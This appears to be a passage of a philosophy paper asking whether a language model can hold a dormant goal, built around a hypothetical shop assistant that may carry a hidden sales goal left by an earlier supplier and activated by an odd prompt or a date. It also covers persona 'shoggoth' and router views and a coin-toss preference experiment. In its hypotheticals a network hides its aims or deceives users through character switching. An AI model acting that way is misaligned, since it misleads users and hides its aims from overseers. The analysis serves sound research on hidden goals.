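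Failing to act doesn't always count against a match with the profile. In Schwitzgebel's example, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but doesn't offer any to a guest, perhaps because he is stingy or someone has threatened him. We excuse this if the exception is narrow and Joe would otherwise act like someone who believes it. Excusing the original Pellow's model would require a much broader exception, since it gave impartial advice in every ordinary conversation. The model matched a small part of the profile if an unusual prompt could bring the goal out, and almost none of it if only further training could.

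An interpretationist would ask what best explains the model's original advice about carpet cleaner. The hypothesis that it was trying to help the user explains the advice well, and adding a secret interest in sales would not improve the explanation. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, describes a bold version of the theory on which someone has a desire exactly when an ideal interpreter's best judgement is that they do. Whether the model had the goal then depends largely on what the interpreter knows. According to Chalmers, Donald Davidson's interpreter knows only how someone behaves, while David Lewis's knows all the physical facts. Lewis's interpreter could therefore examine the weights and find whatever the old supplier had left there.

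The table applies the theories to four possible models and assumes an interpreter who sees only behaviour.

| What the model contains | Representational theory | Dispositional theory | Interpretationist theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of shops and selling, but nothing directed at sales | No goal | No goal | No goal |
| The supplier's old structure, which an odd prompt can activate | Goal | Partial match | Depends on whether the interpreter has seen the odd prompt |
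| The supplier's old structure, which only retraining can release | Goal, if its possible role is enough | Almost no match | No goal |
| Many separate habits that together pass every test for the goal | Probably no goal | Goal | Goal |

All three theories give the same result for the first model, the one the readiness reading describes, so switching between them gives no reason to count mere readiness as a goal.

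The third model is the hardest case for dormancy. Schwitzgebel describes a similar case in his blog post *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief* (2023). An alien called Breana has a stored representation that microbes live beneath the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. She denies this, never plans as if it were true, and wouldn't be surprised to find out it was false. Nothing could remind her that she had ever learned it. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be strange to insist that she believes it, because when we ascribe beliefs we care about how someone would act, feel and reason.

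This is persuasive about Breana, but developers have another reason to care about what is in a model. They routinely retrain models, and a structure that has no effect now might direct the model's behaviour after retraining. Schwitzgebel could add the effects of retraining to the profile, but then the profile would include every goal the model could learn, which is the objection Locke made to innate ideas.

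It seems better to ask separately whether a model wanted something in the everyday sense and whether it contained a structure that could later direct it towards that thing. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, argues that the beliefs people attribute to each other can differ from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs, and that we shouldn't conflate them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise examine a model's internal representations separately from its dispositions to act. The third model contained a structure that could later direct it towards sales, even though it did not want to sell anything in the everyday sense. The claim that its goal was dormant requires only that structure.

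### In-between cases

Schwitzgebel originally argued for his theory partly from the many cases in which it is unclear whether someone believes something. Suppose you had a university friend called Konstantin. Twenty years later, you can recall his name only with effort, and after another twenty you need a strong hint. At some point it is not quite right either to say that you still believe his name is Konstantin or to deny it. Schwitzgebel argued that if believing something means having a representation in your head, there should be a definite answer, because the representation is either there or not.

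In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) reply that a representational theory can explain such cases, and in more detail. They distinguish failures of storage from failures of access. Konstantin's name, for example, is still stored in your memory, but you have trouble accessing it. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend the idea in debates, may instead have conflicting beliefs that prevail in different settings. Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed but drives towards it the next morning anyway. He may have failed to access his new belief and followed a habit.

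Each explanation has a counterpart in the Pellow's case. A goal that only an odd prompt can reach is like Konstantin's name. A model that favours the shop in some settings and advises impartially in others is like Antonio. Ben's drive shows how easily we could mistake a habit for a belief, and we could just as easily mistake a model's habit of naming a shop for a goal.

Moore and Botterill show that representational theories can accommodate these cases, but we still need evidence that something was stored. Picking "Konstantin" from a list of four names shows that you remember something only if you do better than someone who never met him and would guess right a quarter of the time. We need the same sort of comparison to claim that a model has a goal it can't access.

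Storage can also be partial, as with the speech model that kept only traces of German. If training gradually damaged the part of a model that steers its replies towards making a sale, there might be no exact point at which the goal disappeared, even on a representational theory. So there isn't always a yes-or-no fact about whether a goal was there. Other cases can still be clear, just as a toddler is clearly not old even though there is no exact age at which people become old.

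### Whose goal would it be?

A language model can write the words of many characters, so even if everyone agrees that a goal exists, we can still ask whether it belongs to the network or to a character. Marks and colleagues describe several views on this question.

The first is the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster. It holds that the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. An actor who wants higher pay for actors could make Hamlet call for it. Similarly, the network could have a goal that the Assistant lacks, and might one day stop playing the Assistant to pursue that goal. Such a goal could be dormant in a strong sense, because studying the Assistant's character would not reveal it.

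On the opposite view, the network is a neutral simulator, something like an operating system, and only the characters it simulates have goals. If the original model contained a goal of selling things, that goal belonged to a character such as the fictional salesman, and fine-tuning made the Assistant more like him.

On a third view, the network has a simple mechanism, or router, that selects which character to play. Marks and colleagues imagine two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing about events after 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who doesn't know. If it switched to Bob, the system would deceive users even though neither character was lying.

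A router could promote Pellow's in the same way. Whenever a user might be about to buy something, the model could switch to a character who sincerely loves the shop. No character would be trying to increase sales, but the system as a whole would tend to increase them. Whether this met the working definition of a goal would depend on how flexible the router was. If the router tried a second character when the first failed to persuade the user, its behavior would start to look like pursuit of a goal. Marks and colleagues expect a router to be cruder than the characters and perhaps to fail in unfamiliar settings.

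Some evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it continued them as if they were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. If the network had stable aims of its own, they might show up outside the Assistant's dialogues, and the researchers typically found no sign of them there. But a network that hid its aims well might also show no signs.

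*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that characters with very different preferences largely shared an internal direction that predicted which of two tasks the model would choose. One of these characters, Aura, was an AI that liked philosophical reflection and disliked rote formatting. Steering along the direction changed the choices of Gemma 3 27B. The same machinery seems to represent whatever the current character prefers, which fits the earlier example of a thermostat whose dial someone turns. A model could have everything it needed to pursue a preference for Pellow's before any of its characters had that preference.

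Other philosophers would locate the goal in the conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we interact with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These quasi-agents are virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not the model itself. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that the characters in such conversations could have minds against the objection that users merely project minds onto them. If a goal belongs to a conversation, the weights can't have a dormant goal, though they could still contain something that would give every future conversation the same goal.

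*Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that post-training makes the Assistant a privileged character, which the model returns to consistently, and that dedicated mechanisms seem to support it. This makes it more reasonable to ask what the Assistant wanted before and after the 100 conversations than to ask the same about a character that exists only in one conversation, which may seem too short-lived to have a lasting goal. Even so, not every aim that the network can simulate belongs to the Assistant.

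### The coin toss

The coin-toss test by Marks and colleagues, described earlier, shows how hard it can be to tell whose preference a result reflects. In the example, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant planning a mass poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

They repeated this with five tasks the model liked and five it disliked. They paired each liked task with each disliked one and swapped which side of the coin stood for which, giving 50 versions. The model consistently gave a higher probability to the side that stood for the task it liked, which its base model typically did not. Swapping the sides rules out a bias toward the word "heads" as the explanation.

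The base model didn't lean either way in the same test, so the leaning probably came from post-training. Anyone who argues that the base model had the preference all along and post-training released it would have to identify what had been holding it back. The base model could presumably already predict that a helpful assistant would dislike planning a mass poisoning. The results suggest that post-training turned this knowledge about a character into something that affects the model's own predictions.

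It is less clear whose preference this is, because the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text that the model writes. A third possibility is that the model has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which of these explanations is right.

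Showing that a model has a preference also falls well short of showing that it has a goal. The experiment did not test whether the model would try something else if the coin came up tails. Predicting heads also couldn't help the model avoid the task, since a prediction doesn't change how a real coin lands. In the published example, a general reluctance to write harmful text could also explain the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject when given the start of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a dialogue. Pairing two harmless tasks, one of which the model liked less, would help rule this out.

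A version of this test would suit the Pellow's model, because the test needs no fine-tuning that might create the goal. In an unfinished message, a user could say that heads means buying carpet cleaner from the shop the assistant works for and tails means buying it from a rival. If the original model still favoured its employer when the sides were swapped, it would have at least a weak preference before the 100 conversations. If only the fine-tuned model did, the conversations probably created the preference.

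### A map of reachable goals

Given these disagreements, someone might propose that we stop asking whether a goal was dormant or absent. Schwitzgebel wrote of belief that once we know all the relevant dispositions, "There are no further facts to report". Similarly, we could describe a model by a map of the goals it can reach, how many examples or bits of information each takes, and how the model reaches it. A small part of such a map might look like this, with invented figures.

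| Goal | An instruction to pursue it | A date that carries no information about shops | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Pellow's | Works | No effect | 5 conversations |
| Promote public libraries | Works | No effect | 8 conversations |
| Promote the old supplier's own shop | Works | Works | 5 conversations |

The proposal keeps most of what a developer needs to take precautions. The map shows which goals a customer might bring about by accident and which ones a prompt alone could produce. It allows for in-between cases, and people can agree on its entries without first agreeing on a theory of desire. Locke's objection doesn't defeat it, because even if nearly every goal may be reachable somehow, goals differ in how they can be reached and how much effort that takes.

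The main loss is an explanation of why a goal takes as much fine-tuning as it does. Two goals can need the same amount for different reasons, as the first and third do here. If the third depends on a structure that the old supplier built, fine-tuning might also bring back other things the supplier taught, such as advice to pay by instalments. You can't tell that from the amount of fine-tuning alone, or work out how to make the model safer. A developer might be able to remove an old structure, but the readiness to learn about shops may be hard to remove without making the model worse at its job.

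A supporter of the map could reply that it can also record what else returns with each goal and what happens when a researcher deletes each part of the network. This is right in principle, since a map that included the effect of every possible change to the weights would leave people little to disagree about except terminology. But nobody could draw that map, because a large model has billions of weights and far more possible prompts than anyone could try. Real maps will cover only the routes that someone has thought to test. A claim that a model contains a particular structure is useful partly because researchers can use it to predict what will happen on the untested routes.

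The distinction between dormant and absent goals also holds in the map's date column. A date can't supply a target, so the goal of promoting the old supplier's shop must already be in the weights. For prompts that supply part of a goal, the map's finer grades would be more accurate than "dormant" or "absent".
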